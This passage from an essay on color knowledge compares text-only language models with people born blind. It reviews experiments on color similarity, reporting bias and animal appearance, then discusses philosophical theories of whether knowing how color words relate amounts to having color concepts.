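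Loyola and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read color information from the vectors. Using the early layers of three text-only models, a classifier could tell warm colors from cool ones with 91 to 97 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. This distinction is coarse, and spotting the word "blue" in a description is often enough to make it. The researchers report that layers closer to CIELAB also do better on such tasks, but only 15 of the 120 correlations they calculated were statistically significant.

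### Names for unfamiliar coordinates

A model could get the relations between color words right without being able to connect the words to particular colors. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a few examples would enable a model to make that connection. They used GPT-3 and four smaller GPT-2 models, all trained only on text. Since these models could not take colors as input, the researchers gave them RGB codes, which specify a color on a screen by its amounts of red, green and blue light, such as (255, 0, 0) for pure red.

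Each prompt gave the names of the three primary colors, the three secondary colors and 57 others from one region of the color space, such as shades of red. The model then had to name colors from a different region, such as shades of blue.

Web pages contain many tables of RGB codes, so a model might have memorized the answers. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick rotated the color space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which pairs "red" with the code of another color but keeps the relations among the colors the same. They compare this to being lost in the woods with someone who points east and calls it north. You would wrongly but consistently infer that west is south. They also made a version that assigned names to codes at random, without preserving the relations.

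GPT-3's three most likely answers included the right name 34 percent of the time in the original space and 36 percent in the rotated ones, but only 13 percent in the random one. The largest GPT-2 model scored 19, 18 and 16 percent respectively, so it made little or no use of the relations between colors. GPT-3's wrong answers were often close to the right color. On average, its answers were 96 units away, compared with 175 for color names picked at random.

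The rotated pairs of names and codes in this experiment are unlikely to have been in GPT-3's training data. *Representation in large language models* (2025) therefore concludes that the natural explanation is that GPT-3 had learned a representation of the structure of color space, which let it infer where new colors belonged from what it had been told about others.

However, the lenient scoring allows a simpler explanation. If the right answer was "deep tuscan red", "red" counted as correct. A model could therefore get credit for answering "blue" when given the unfamiliar code for "navy blue", just because that code was numerically close to the example for blue. It would not need any information about how colors are related. This strategy works equally well in a rotated space and fails in a random one, which is the pattern Patel and Pavlick found.

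The paper reports that scores are lower but follow the same trends when only the exact name counts, which suggests that GPT-3 was doing more than this. It also acknowledges that a rough sense of which numbers are close together may be enough for the colors tested. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-3 was not relying on memorized tables, but weaker evidence that it had learned a detailed map of color from text.

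### Similarity ratings from people and models

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for similarity ratings directly. Only GPT-4 had been trained on images as well as text. The study covered color, taste, pitch, loudness, consonants and the timbre of instruments. The researchers described 14 colors by their hex codes, which contain the same three numbers as RGB codes in a different notation. Each prompt included three ratings by people to show the model what kind of answer to give.

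GPT-4's color ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with people's, and both text-only models' correlations were above 0.6. GPT-4's correlation for pitch was 0.92. The highest correlations for taste and timbre were 0.54 and 0.42, both from GPT-3.5. Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's color ratings produced the color circle.

GPT-4's advantage over the text-only models was no greater for color than for most of the other senses. It exceeded their average by 0.15 for color, 0.16 for pitch and 0.16 for taste. Marjieh and colleagues infer that the improvement came from more or better text, since pictures should help little with pitch. That is reasonable for the improvement as a whole, but images may still have contributed to GPT-4's color ratings.

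The researchers also had people and models choose one of 15 names for each of 330 color chips, which the models again received as hex codes. On a scale where 1 means that two groups divide the chips identically and 0 means chance agreement, the English names chosen by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 0.39, 0.50 and 0.59 against people's. Two groups of English speakers, one online and one in a laboratory, scored 0.73 against each other on a similar task. GPT-4 overused "turquoise", which was its most common name for 46 chips, compared with 15 for people. But when the researchers asked in Russian, it separated light blue from dark blue, as Russian speakers do.

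Hex codes make these results hard to interpret. A hex code is already a set of coordinates, so a model could produce plausible ratings just by comparing the numbers. We need to know how well comparing the numbers would work without a language model.

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, compared human and language-model judgments of color similarity. They used similarity ratings of 93 colors from 426 people with typical color vision and 257 people with red-green color blindness, all of whom had looked at the colors. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate every pair from the hex codes, without examples. They also calculated the distances between the colors in RGB and CIELAB.

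GPT-3.5, the text-only model, had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with color-typical people, barely higher than the 0.60 for plain RGB distances. So a correlation above 0.6 from a text-only model is not impressive in itself, at least for these 93 colors. The correlation was 0.71 for CIELAB and highest for GPT-4, at 0.77.

Kawakita and colleagues then used a stricter test than representational similarity analysis, which assumes from the start that red in one table corresponds to red in the other. That analysis can give a high score when reds are far from blues in both tables, even if the individual reds are in the wrong places relative to each other. Kawakita and colleagues cite a case with a correlation of 0.95 in which no individual items lined up.

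Label-free alignment removes the color names from both tables and tries to work out from the distances alone which color in one table corresponds to which in the other. In the four-color example above, blue is easy to find without its name, because in both tables it is the color farthest from the others overall. Telling red from yellow takes more care. The method tries out ways of pairing the colors and looks for the one that makes the distances agree best. In symbols, it minimizes

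Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

over all i, j, k and l. D_ij is the distance between colors i and j in the first table, D′_kl is the distance between k and l in the second, and Γ_ik is how strongly the method pairs i with k. A pairing is costly if it sets two colors that are close together in one table against two that are far apart in the other. Since the search can get stuck on a poor solution, the researchers ran it 500 times and kept the best result. Only then did they restore the names and count how many colors had been paired with themselves.

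| Compared with color-typical people | Trained on images? | Spearman correlation | Colors matched, of 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 0.77 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 0.62 | 11 |
| CIELAB distances | – | 0.71 | 4 |
| RGB distances | – | 0.60 | 5 |
| Red-green color-blind people | – | 0.57 | 7 |

GPT-4's ratings reproduced people's color structure closely enough to identify 85 of the 93 colors from their relations to one another, where chance would give one. Distances in RGB or CIELAB didn't produce a similar result, so GPT-4 can't have been just calculating distances in one of those spaces. GPT-3.5 matched only 11 colors exactly, but it usually paired a color with itself or with a similar one. It got the overall structure right, as the blind students in Marmor's experiment did, but much of the detail wrong.

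The color-blind participants saw the colors, yet their ratings matched those of color-typical people on only 7 of them. GPT-4, working from color codes, gave ratings much closer to the typical ones than theirs were. Shepard and Cooper's color-blind participants also gave more typical judgments when working from color names than when looking at the colors. How closely someone's judgments match those of people with typical vision is therefore a poor guide to whether they have typical vision, or any vision. Philosophers also disagree about whether a color's place in such a structure is enough to determine what it is like to see it.

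GPT-4 rated the colors from text prompts, but Kawakita and colleagues say its ratings may reflect a combination of text and images, so its 85 matches can't be credited to text alone. When they showed a version of GPT-4 the colors as patches, it did slightly worse than it had with codes, so its success did not depend on seeing the colors during the test. But it could still have learned something from images during training. GPT-4 is also only one model. Later models trained on images still judge some small color differences unreliably, as Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*.

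CIELAB is supposed to approximate human perception, but its distances matched people's ratings less well than GPT-4's did. A model that represented color similarity exactly as people do would therefore not get a perfect score against CIELAB. Using CIELAB as the standard may account for some of the weakness that Loyola and colleagues found in word vectors, though probably not most of it, since the descriptions without basic color terms scored close to zero.

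### Where models and people disagree

Color may be an unusually easy subject for a text-only model, because people write a great deal about how colors are related. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied a much wider range of concepts in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had four models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales and compared the answers with existing human ratings. Seven scales, including one for how exciting or calming a thing is, did not ask directly about the senses or the body. Six asked how much people experience a thing through a particular sense, such as a flower through smell, and five asked about actions with parts of the body.

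Of the four models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had been trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also been trained on images. Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with each other. On the seven scales that didn't ask about the senses or the body, GPT-3.5 met this standard on four and PaLM on two. Neither text-only model met it on any of the eleven sensory and motor scales. GPT-4 met it on all seven non-sensory, non-motor scales, four of the six sensory scales and two of the five motor scales.

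In an earlier version of the work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment* (2023), GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.90 for how good or bad things are, but at only 0.27 for how much people experience things by sight. GPT-4 reached 0.76 on the visual scale. For the word "red", which the paper plots as an example, both models' ratings diverged from people's on sensory and motor features.

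These findings are compatible with the models' successes on color because the tasks differ. Reproducing the color circle requires information about how colors relate to one another, which people often supply when they call something reddish orange or describe a sunset. People seldom write down how strongly they experience a flower by smell or by touch, which is what the rating task requires. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that the models did worst overall on the motor scales because language describes the motor side of concepts less often.

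The visual scale may be the more relevant test of the concept of seeing red. A model could place orange between red and yellow without any information about which sense people use to tell them apart. The visual scale concerns people's experience of a thing, and GPT-3.5 did badly on it.

GPT-3.5 may just have been poor at the rating task, though. In a similar experiment, *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), larger GPT models' ratings broadly followed people's, but GPT-3.5's again did not. Xu and colleagues checked the models' answers against other sets of ratings, but they chose scales on which the models had already agreed strongly with people, so the check does little to explain why GPT-3.5 scored so low on the visual scale.

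Xu and colleagues also disagree with Marjieh and colleagues about what training on images contributed to GPT-4. They found that GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in improvement, compared with 26 percent for Gemini and PaLM. Marjieh and colleagues had found that GPT-4 improved about as much on pitch as on color. Both results could be correct, because images might help a model judge how visual a flower is without helping it compare two hex codes. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and neither team could retrain it without images to isolate their effect.

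### A prompt to imagine seeing

A text-only model may also contain more sensory information than its answers to direct questions show. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) tested this in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* with the Qwen3 models, which they describe as trained only on text. They gave the models captions of 1,024 images from Wikipedia, sometimes with an instruction to imagine seeing what the caption described. They then compared the models' vectors for the captions with the vectors that DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, produced for the images.

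For each caption, the researchers used Qwen3 to find its nearest neighbors among the other captions, and the vision model DINOv2 to find the nearest neighbors of its image. The more neighbors the two lists shared, the more similar the models' structures. Instructing the largest Qwen3 model to see moved it closer to the vision model and further from a model trained on sounds. Instructing it to hear had the opposite effect.

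The change depended on what Qwen3 wrote. The instruction made the match worse if the researchers took the vectors as soon as the model had read the caption. It helped only when they let the model continue for 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, and averaged the vectors over that text. For the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a dish, Qwen3 without the instruction wrote about where the dish comes from and where it is popular. The caption's nearest neighbors then included a species of lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural center in South Korea. With the instruction, Qwen3 wrote about fried rice, omelette and sauce, and the nearest neighbors were other dishes.

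Wang and colleagues checked that visual vocabulary alone could not explain the effect. Adding ten random visual words to each caption made the match worse. Removing sensory words from the model's text also weakened the match, even though the rewritten text described the same events. So the words had to be visual and suit the scene. The instruction also raised a Qwen3 model's score on yes-or-no questions about images, answered from captions alone, from 64.8 to 67.1 percent.

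Qwen3 wrote down what such a scene would probably look like, and its vectors then reflected the description. If "perceive" means more than that, the paper's title claims too much. The experiment also compared whole scenes and used another computer model as the standard, so it is weak evidence about whether Qwen3 arranges colors as people do. Still, it shows that text-only models can contain visual information that they don't use unless prompted. The blind participants in Connolly's experiment were similar in one respect, since they could name the colors of fruits but didn't use color to group them.

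This makes it harder to set an upper limit on what text provides. Loyola and colleagues read the vectors for bare color descriptions, without letting the models elaborate, and their largest model had nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with 32 billion for the largest Qwen3 model that Wang and colleagues used. None of these experiments applied label-free alignment to the color ratings of a text-only model as recent as Qwen3. If such a model matched 85 colors, images would no longer seem necessary to explain GPT-4's result. If it matched about 11, as GPT-3.5 did, text would seem to supply the shape of the color circle but not much of the detail.

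## Do blind people and language models learn about color in the same way?

People born blind and text-only language models both depend on language for most of what they know about color, but they probably use it differently. Blind people seem to infer a good deal about color from what they know about kinds of things, while language models can draw on far more text than anyone could read.

According to one account, a learner without sight picks up color knowledge from patterns of word use. The simplest pattern is a plain statement, such as "elephants are gray", which a person can remember. Less obvious patterns arise because words with related meanings tend to appear near the same other words. According to a rival account, the learner infers how things look from general beliefs about kinds of things. For example, someone who believes that animals of one species usually share a color can infer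 the color of other crows after hearing about just one. Similarly, a person who knows that ostriches are birds can infer that they have feathers.

### Sorting animals by shape, texture and color

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared the two accounts by asking people about animals. The study tested 20 congenitally blind adults and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Another 35 sighted people did some of the tasks online, and their answers served as a standard.

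Participants arranged 13 animals by size and 15 by height, using cards in print or braille. They sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by color, and described each pile in words. They also picked the animal with the most unusual shape from each set of three, and said whether particular animals had skin, scales, feathers or fur.

On average, the blind and sighted groups ranked the animals by size in nearly the same order. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants bigger than rhinos. But individual blind participants were less accurate. They gave half of the animals the same rank as the online group did, while sighted participants did so for 81 percent.

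The sorting tasks produced the most important result. Kim and colleagues measured how easily sighted people could describe each feature by calculating the chance that two words picked at random from their descriptions of an animal's pile would match. They then correlated each person's piles with the sighted group's.

| Feature | Chance of the same word | Sighted person with sighted group | Blind person with sighted group |
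|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Texture | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Color | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that remembering sighted people's descriptions is not the main way blind people learn about appearance. If it were, blind people should know most about the features that are easiest to describe, and color was by far the easiest. Sighted participants labeled their color piles with the same few terms, such as "gray" or "black and white", but their descriptions of shape were long and often fit several piles. Yet blind participants sorted by shape almost as sighted participants did, while their color piles had little in common with those of sighted participants.

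The blind participants' mistakes suggested that their main source might be inference from the kind of animal. Half of them said that hippos have fur, which is a sensible guess about a mammal, while almost all the sighted participants said skin. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most unusual shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, because giraffes and ostriches both have long necks and legs. Most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. More blind than sighted participants said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

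Kim and colleagues think that inferring an animal's appearance from its kind works better for shape and texture than for color, because color has little to do with what kind of animal it is. Polar bears, sheep and swans, for example, are all white. Yet when participants sorted animals into piles by color, the blind participants' piles followed biological relatedness to some extent, while the sighted participants' piles did not.

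Locke would have explained the results differently. Blind people may find it harder to remember that polar bears are white than that an object is round, because touch gives them the idea of shape but not of color. Kim and colleagues admit their data can't fully exclude this, but they point out that blind people do learn other facts about color.

### Can word patterns do the work of inference?

In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (2019), Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan argued that Kim and colleagues had been too quick to reject language as a source of such knowledge. They used simple programs that learn a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. These programs have no built-in procedure for reasoning about animals, but the distances between their vectors for animal names correlated with people's judgments of shape, texture and color. Although the correlation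 was much weaker for color than for shape, the vectors still predicted some of the blind participants' color sorting.

The vectors also reflected which animals are biologically related. A blind person could therefore use word patterns to learn the classification that Kim and colleagues think she reasons from. The programs also did fairly well on verbs such as "sparkle." Their similarity scores correlated at 0.63 with blind people's ratings and 0.59 with sighted people's.

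Kim, Elli and Bedny replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019) that they had never meant to deny the importance of language. In their view, a blind person learns from language that lions are mammals and infers that they have fur, without needing to track how often "lion" appears in the same sort of text as "fur". They pointed out that, for every feature, blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the program. The program also made mistakes no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish.

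The goldfish mistake is stronger evidence against the program Lewis and colleagues used, which was simple by today's standards, than against learning from word patterns in general. Their letter shows that text contains information about how animals look, but not that blind people learn it the same way. Judging hippos to be furry doesn't settle the matter, because a learner who associates "hippo" with the names of other mammals might also associate it with fur, without any reasoning. Invented objects are a better test because nobody has written about them. In the 2021 study of color explanations, blind participants made sensible judgments about those as well.

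### Green bananas and white elephants

Kim and colleagues had assumed that people often mention whatever is easy to describe. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, showed that this is false for animal colors. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the 30 animals in the sorting task. For 23 of them, the color people mentioned most often was not the animal's usual color. "White elephant", for example, was more common than "gray elephant". When people gave an animal a color, it was the usual one only a quarter of the time.

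This largely undermines the argument from ease of description. Blind participants may have done badly on color because sighted people seldom tell them the right colors, not because blind people make little use of descriptions. Ostarek and colleagues also argued that inference can't replace learning from language, since a blind person probably has to learn from other people that an ostrich is a bird. Kim and colleagues accept that she may well learn it that way, so they and their critics disagree mainly about what she does with the information afterwards.

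The pattern in the subtitles is an example of reporting bias, people's tendency not to state the obvious. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers try to give only as much information as a listener needs. A shopper who wants bananas has no reason to ask for yellow ones, but may well mention that the ones in the shop are green. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in a large collection of books. In the same collection, a color word came before the name of an object about 20 percent of the time for things that can be any color, such as shirts and cars. The figure was under 6 percent for things with one typical color, such as carrots, so people mention color less often when an object has a typical color to learn.

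To test whether language models have this bias too, Paik and colleagues asked people how often 521 common objects appear in each of eleven colors. They had GPT-2 and two other families of text-only models fill in the color in sentences like "Most bananas are ...". The models' answers were closer to the misleading frequencies in text than to people's judgments. The best model in each family chose the most common color for only 34 to 43 percent of objects with one typical color, even with the wording that suited the model best for each object.

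Reporting bias affects blind people differently. It leaves gaps in their knowledge, such as the color of bananas, and only about half of the blind participants said polar bears are white. But they don't seem to adopt the wrong colors that dominate in text. In *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny reexamined the labels participants had given their color piles. Blind participants' labels varied more than those of sighted participants, but they named an animal's usual color more often than any unusual one.

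People can avoid the error because they interpret what they hear. Kim and colleagues note that "this crow is white" conveys something different from "crows are black". Many of the misleading phrases in the subtitles were names or idioms, such as "Pink Panther" and "black sheep", and a listener who knows this won't take them as descriptions of real panthers and sheep. Listeners can even learn from the bias, because if someone bothers to say that a banana is green, bananas are probably not usually green.

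Hauptman and colleagues, citing Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan's *Learning about color from language* (2025), report that large current language models readily give the colors that sighted people give, while smaller ones still sometimes call bananas green. GPT-4 answers "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, a kind of salamander. A large enough collection of text contains many plain statements of obvious facts, even if they make up a small share of it, and a large model can retain them, whereas a blind person who heard once, years ago, that polar bears are white may have forgotten it.

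### How blue comes to be cold

Text can also convey information about color indirectly. Saysani and colleagues asked 12 people born without any vision and 20 sighted people to rate colors on scales such as cold to hot, and the two groups gave similar ratings. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (2021), van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan tested whether word patterns in text could account for these ratings.

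Their program was of the same simple kind that Lewis and colleagues had used. Subtracting the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" gives a direction that runs from cold to hot. The score for blue on this scale is

cos(hot − cold, blue),

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A lower score puts a color nearer to the cold end.

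The scores predicted participants' ratings best when the program had learned from fiction. When one color scored a standard deviation higher than another, sighted participants rated it 0.68 of a standard deviation higher on average, and blind participants 0.46. Text from the web gave worse predictions, although there was about ten times as much of it. Van Paridon and colleagues suggest that fiction contains more phrases like "turning blue" for someone who is cold.

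They then removed sentences from the fiction and retrained the program to see where the information came from. Removing every sentence that contained both a color word and one of the adjectives made no real difference, so the program had not needed sentences that call blue cold. They next asked a hundred students to name things that fit a color and an adjective, such as something red and fast, and removed every sentence that contained one of the common answers. This time the scores predicted people's ratings much less accurately. The program had evidently connected colors with adjectives through things that have both properties, such as snow, which is white and cold.

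Blind people could also learn about color this way, and reporting bias should affect it less because nobody has to state the connection outright. But the experiment is only weak evidence that they do. The word patterns predicted sighted people's ratings better than blind people's, although blind people depend more on language for what they know about color. This may be partly because the blind participants differed more from one another. Also, sighted students who read more fiction were no closer than other sighted students to the patterns in fiction when they gave their ratings.

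### From models to people

Hauptman and colleagues compared blind people directly with GPT-4 by asking it the same questions about how many colors man-made objects have. They call GPT-4 text-only, although it was also trained on images. Like people, GPT-4 gave more colors to objects that benefit from being colorful. The differences in its answers within pairs, such as the fairy tale book and the instruction manual, correlated at 0.60 with those of blind people. The correlation with sighted people was only 0.23, too low to be statistically significant with 30 pairs.

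Hauptman and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 learn about color from language in partly different ways. The correlations could also mean that GPT-4 and blind people both rely on language where sighted people rely on memories of particular objects. GPT-4's answer about scrapbooking tape does suggest a real difference, because it gave the tape far more colors than its other objects, while blind and sighted people both thought the tape fairly ordinary. GPT-4's explanations do little to show how it reached its answers. For example, it justified its estimate for instruction manuals by referring to "most I've seen", as a sighted person might.

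Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue that word patterns and reasoning are less distinct than they seem. They regard a vocabulary as a store of useful distinctions that earlier speakers worked out. They say that to predict the next word well enough, a model has to learn a compressed version of the world people write about, including how colors are related and what causes what. If they are right, a large model could learn from word patterns to make the inferences that Kim and colleagues attribute to blind people. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether current models do this or rely on memory.

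Lupyan and colleagues also think that language shapes the thinking of people who can see. They cite research in which people who lost language through brain damage had trouble recognizing that cherries and bricks are alike in color. Sighted people may therefore need some help from words to think about color separately from colored objects.

A language model is still not a good stand-in for a blind person. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3, and Lupyan and colleagues concede that models receive vastly more language than any person. When a text-only model gets something right about color, this shows that the information is in text and that some learner can extract it, but not that a blind person could extract it from a lifetime of conversation and reading. A model trained on roughly as much language as one person encounters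 would be a fairer comparison.

Blind people don't learn from language alone, so a text-only model's failure doesn't show that they must fail too. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) reports that blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals, but just as readily for objects that people handle. Touch can't reveal a color, but it can give a blind person more to connect with the color's name. If she learns that snow is white, she can associate white with something she has felt melting in her hand, whereas a text-only model has only other sentences about snow.

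## Is knowing how color words connect enough to have color concepts?

Knowing how color words connect is enough to have color concepts on some theories of concepts but not on others. If a concept is defined by its role in inferences, people born blind have most of the concept of red. If having the concept also requires some way to tell that a thing is red, a blind person can use a device that detects color. Blindness rules out having the concept only if having it requires the experience of seeing red. Text-only models face further obstacles on nearly every theory.

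### Inferences between claims

Inferential-role theories hold that a concept gets its content from the inferences it takes part in. In the 1950s, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars compared using a language to playing a game. Simonelli (2023), in *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*, applies the comparison to "The ball is red". Some moves lead from one claim to another. For example, if the ball is scarlet, it is red, and if it is red, it is colored and can't be green. If the ball is red and the cube is pink, the ball is darker than the cube. A speaker enters the game through perception, as when she sees a red ball and calls it red, and leaves it through action, as when she stops at a red light.

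Ned Block defended a similar theory about thoughts in the 1980s. The role he described runs from sensory stimulation through reasoning to behavior and includes nothing outside the body. He left the relation between thoughts and things outside the body to a separate part of the theory.

Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, asks how a parrot that squawks "that's red" whenever it sees something red differs from a person who makes the same noise. Wanderer uses this question in *Parrots* to introduce Brandom's view of mind and language. Brandom answers that the parrot draws no conclusions, such as that a red thing is colored. A person born blind can't respond to red things by sight, but she can draw conclusions about them. She knows that red excludes green, that a purple mug is redder than a blue one, and that a stop sign is red so that drivers will notice it.

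How much of the concept she has therefore depends on which steps count as part of it. Brandom distinguishes strong inferentialism from hyper-inferentialism. Hyper-inferentialism counts only inferences from claims to other claims, so a hyper-inferentialist should say that she has nearly the whole concept, apart from some gaps about the colors of bananas and polar bears. Most commentators take strong inferentialism to include the step from perceiving to judging as well, so a strong inferentialist should say that she lacks the part that lets people apply "red" just by looking.

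Brandom describes himself as a strong inferentialist. Simonelli argues that Brandom's theory is really hyper-inferentialist, and that it has to be, because the strong version is circular. An inferentialist tries to explain what "red" means by giving the rules for its use. If one of the rules is that a person who sees something red may call it red, the explanation uses the concept it was supposed to explain.

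Simonelli replaces that rule with inferences about other people. If a red ball is in front of Anna and the light is good, she is positioned to see that it is red. If she is also a capable perceiver of colors, as most adults are unless they are color-blind, we can infer that she sees, and therefore knows, that the ball is red, without Anna inferring anything herself.

A blind person can follow all of these rules. She can conclude that Anna sees that the ball is red and that she herself does not, so on this account she understands a good deal of talk about seeing colors. The rules cover seeing that something is red, but the sense of "seeing red" that matters here is having something look red, which can happen even when the thing is a white wall. We could add a rule that white walls look red under red lamps, and she could learn that too. An opponent will reply that all such rules specify when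 people are in the state of seeing red, but not what that state is.

Critics also complain that hyper-inferentialism cuts thought off from the world. Simonelli replies by separating the question of what "red" means from the questions of how a given speaker knows that a ball is red and why a community has the rules it has for the word. Eyes and light help explain the last two. This reply fits a blind person well, because she uses a word whose rules sighted people shaped by looking at things.

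Text-only models learn how words connect, but that may not be enough for them to have color concepts on Brandom's inferentialist view, in which making a claim means taking on a commitment that others can hold you to. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues from an inferentialist standpoint that language models lack the standing to take on such commitments and so do not qualify as language users. If so, a model that writes "red things are colored" has not made a claim, however reliably it produces such sentences. This doubt does not arise for blind people, who make promises, defend opinions and admit mistakes like anyone else.

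### Judging from the look of a thing

Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) makes visual experience part of what it takes to have the concept of red. Ludwig (1994) explains in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind* that Peacocke identifies each concept by what a thinker must do to possess it. The simplest example is "and". A thinker has this concept if there is some concept C for which she finds three kinds of step compelling in themselves, without deriving them from anything else: from p and q to "p C q", from "p C q" to p, and from "p C q" to q.

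The main condition for having the concept red is that the thinker must be disposed to judge "that is red" when her visual experience presents an object in the appropriate way and she takes the light to be normal and her eyes to be working. The second condition is that she must be disposed to judge that an object she isn't looking at is red if she thinks it has whatever physical property makes objects look that way.

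It is hard to say what "the appropriate way" is without being circular. As Smith explains in *Peacocke on red and red′*, we seem to have to define "red" in terms of "looks red", but "looks red" contains the word "red". Peacocke's solution is to introduce red′ (pronounced "red prime"), a property of the visual experience itself. Ripe tomatoes are red, and the experiences people normally have when looking at them are red′. Peacocke grants that people can have the concept of red without having the concept of red′. A small child who calls things red by looking at them must have red′ experiences but needs no concept of them.

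A person born blind has no red′ experiences and so fails the main condition. She also seems to lack the disposition itself, not just the chance to use it. If surgeons gave her sight tomorrow, she presumably wouldn't know by looking which of the colors around her was red. She could recognize a tomato by touch and work out which color was red, but only by reasoning from what she knows about tomatoes. A text-only model has no visual experience either, and nothing in view to think of as "that". Peacocke's condition for red doesn't cover the concept of seeing red. A parallel condition for that concept would presumably require a thinker to judge "I am seeing red" directly from being in that state, which neither a blind person nor a text-only model could do.

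Jerry Fodor thought this way of defining concept possession was a mistake. He used "pragmatism" to mean the idea that having a concept consists in knowing how to use it. In his view, having the concept of red is just being able to think about red things as red, and what someone can do with the concept is a separate question. Peacocke's condition would then describe how sighted people usually recognize red rather than what it takes to think about red.

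The answer depends largely on how finely we divide concepts. Peacocke counts two concepts as different if swapping one for the other can turn a trivial thought into an informative one. "Red is red" is trivial, but "red is the color of ripe tomatoes" can be informative. So even if a blind person fails Peacocke's condition, she may have another concept that refers to the same color. That is enough if we care only about which color she has in mind.

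### A blind person with a color detector

Causal-informational theories explain what a concept is about by what its use tracks. Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state carries the information that something is so if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that other theorists require only that the state make it more probable. On Fodor's causal theory, the concept of red is about red because red things cause people to use it. A white wall under a red lamp can also cause people to use it, but only because red things do, whereas red things would still have this effect if white walls never did.

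Suppose a woman blind from birth buys a talking color detector, a handheld device that shines a light on a surface, measures the reflected light and says the name of the color. Suppose also that it says "red" for 98 percent of red things and 1 percent of other things, and that a tenth of the things she tests are red. Out of 1,000 things, she will hear "red" for 98 of the 100 red ones and 9 of the 900 others. When she hears "red", the probability that the thing is red is 98/107, or about 92 percent, up from 10 percent before the test. That falls short of Dretske's standard, but so does ordinary color vision if we count every case of unusual lighting. Dretske could treat a glossy surface that fools the detector as an unsuitable background condition, just like a red lamp that fools a sighted person.

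At first the woman has to reason that the detector is usually right, so her scarf must be red. After a few months she may simply think "red" when she hears the voice, as a sighted person does on looking. She then goes straight from perception to judgment. Strong inferentialists said she lacked this kind of step, and they have no obvious reason to insist that the perception be visual. Peacocke does, because hearing a voice is not a red′ experience.

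Ivanov (2016), in *Observational Concepts and Experience*, also holds that tracking is not enough. He opposes the view that a simple concept is like a labeled file for collecting information about whatever the label tracks. He tests this view with an idealized form of blindsight, in which visual information prompts beliefs as readily as normal sight does, but the person has no visual experience. If tracking were enough, this person would have the same basic concepts of visible properties as anyone else. Ivanov thinks something essential is missing, because only conscious experience gives a thinker the right kind of knowledge of what those concepts refer to.

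Many people will share his intuition, but it may be about knowing how red looks rather than being able to think about it. Neither the person with idealized blindsight nor the woman with the detector knows how anything looks, but that doesn't show that they can't think about red. The woman can wonder whether her scarf is red, test it, find that it isn't and complain to the shop.

Tracking red can't be enough for having the concept, though, since the detector tracks red better than its owner does, and nobody supposes that it has concepts. Fodor also required that a representation affect what a system does in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. The detector's measurement only triggers a recorded word, while the woman's thought that her scarf is red can combine with almost anything else she believes or wants.

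Another problem is that her thought tracks red surfaces less closely than it tracks a nearer cause, the sound of the detector's voice. We therefore need to explain why her thought is about the surfaces and not the sound. The same problem arises for a sighted person, whose thought could be about the light reaching her eyes. A common reply, which Dretske helped to develop, is that a thinker can learn about the same thing by several routes, and that her thought is about what the routes have in common. The woman can use the detector, ask a friend or read a braille label on the scarf, and what these routes have in common is the scarf's color.

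The woman can't use the detector to track whether somebody is seeing red, because it responds to surfaces, not people. She has to rely on what people do and say. Suppose Anna picks up a white shirt under a red lamp and calls it red, while the detector, which supplies its own light, announces "white". If the woman thinks "it looks red to Anna", her thought is tracking something about Anna, not the color of the shirt. By the standard of causal-informational theories, she is on her way to a concept of seeing red, although her thought might so far be tracking only what Anna is inclined to say.

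### What a model's training text tracks

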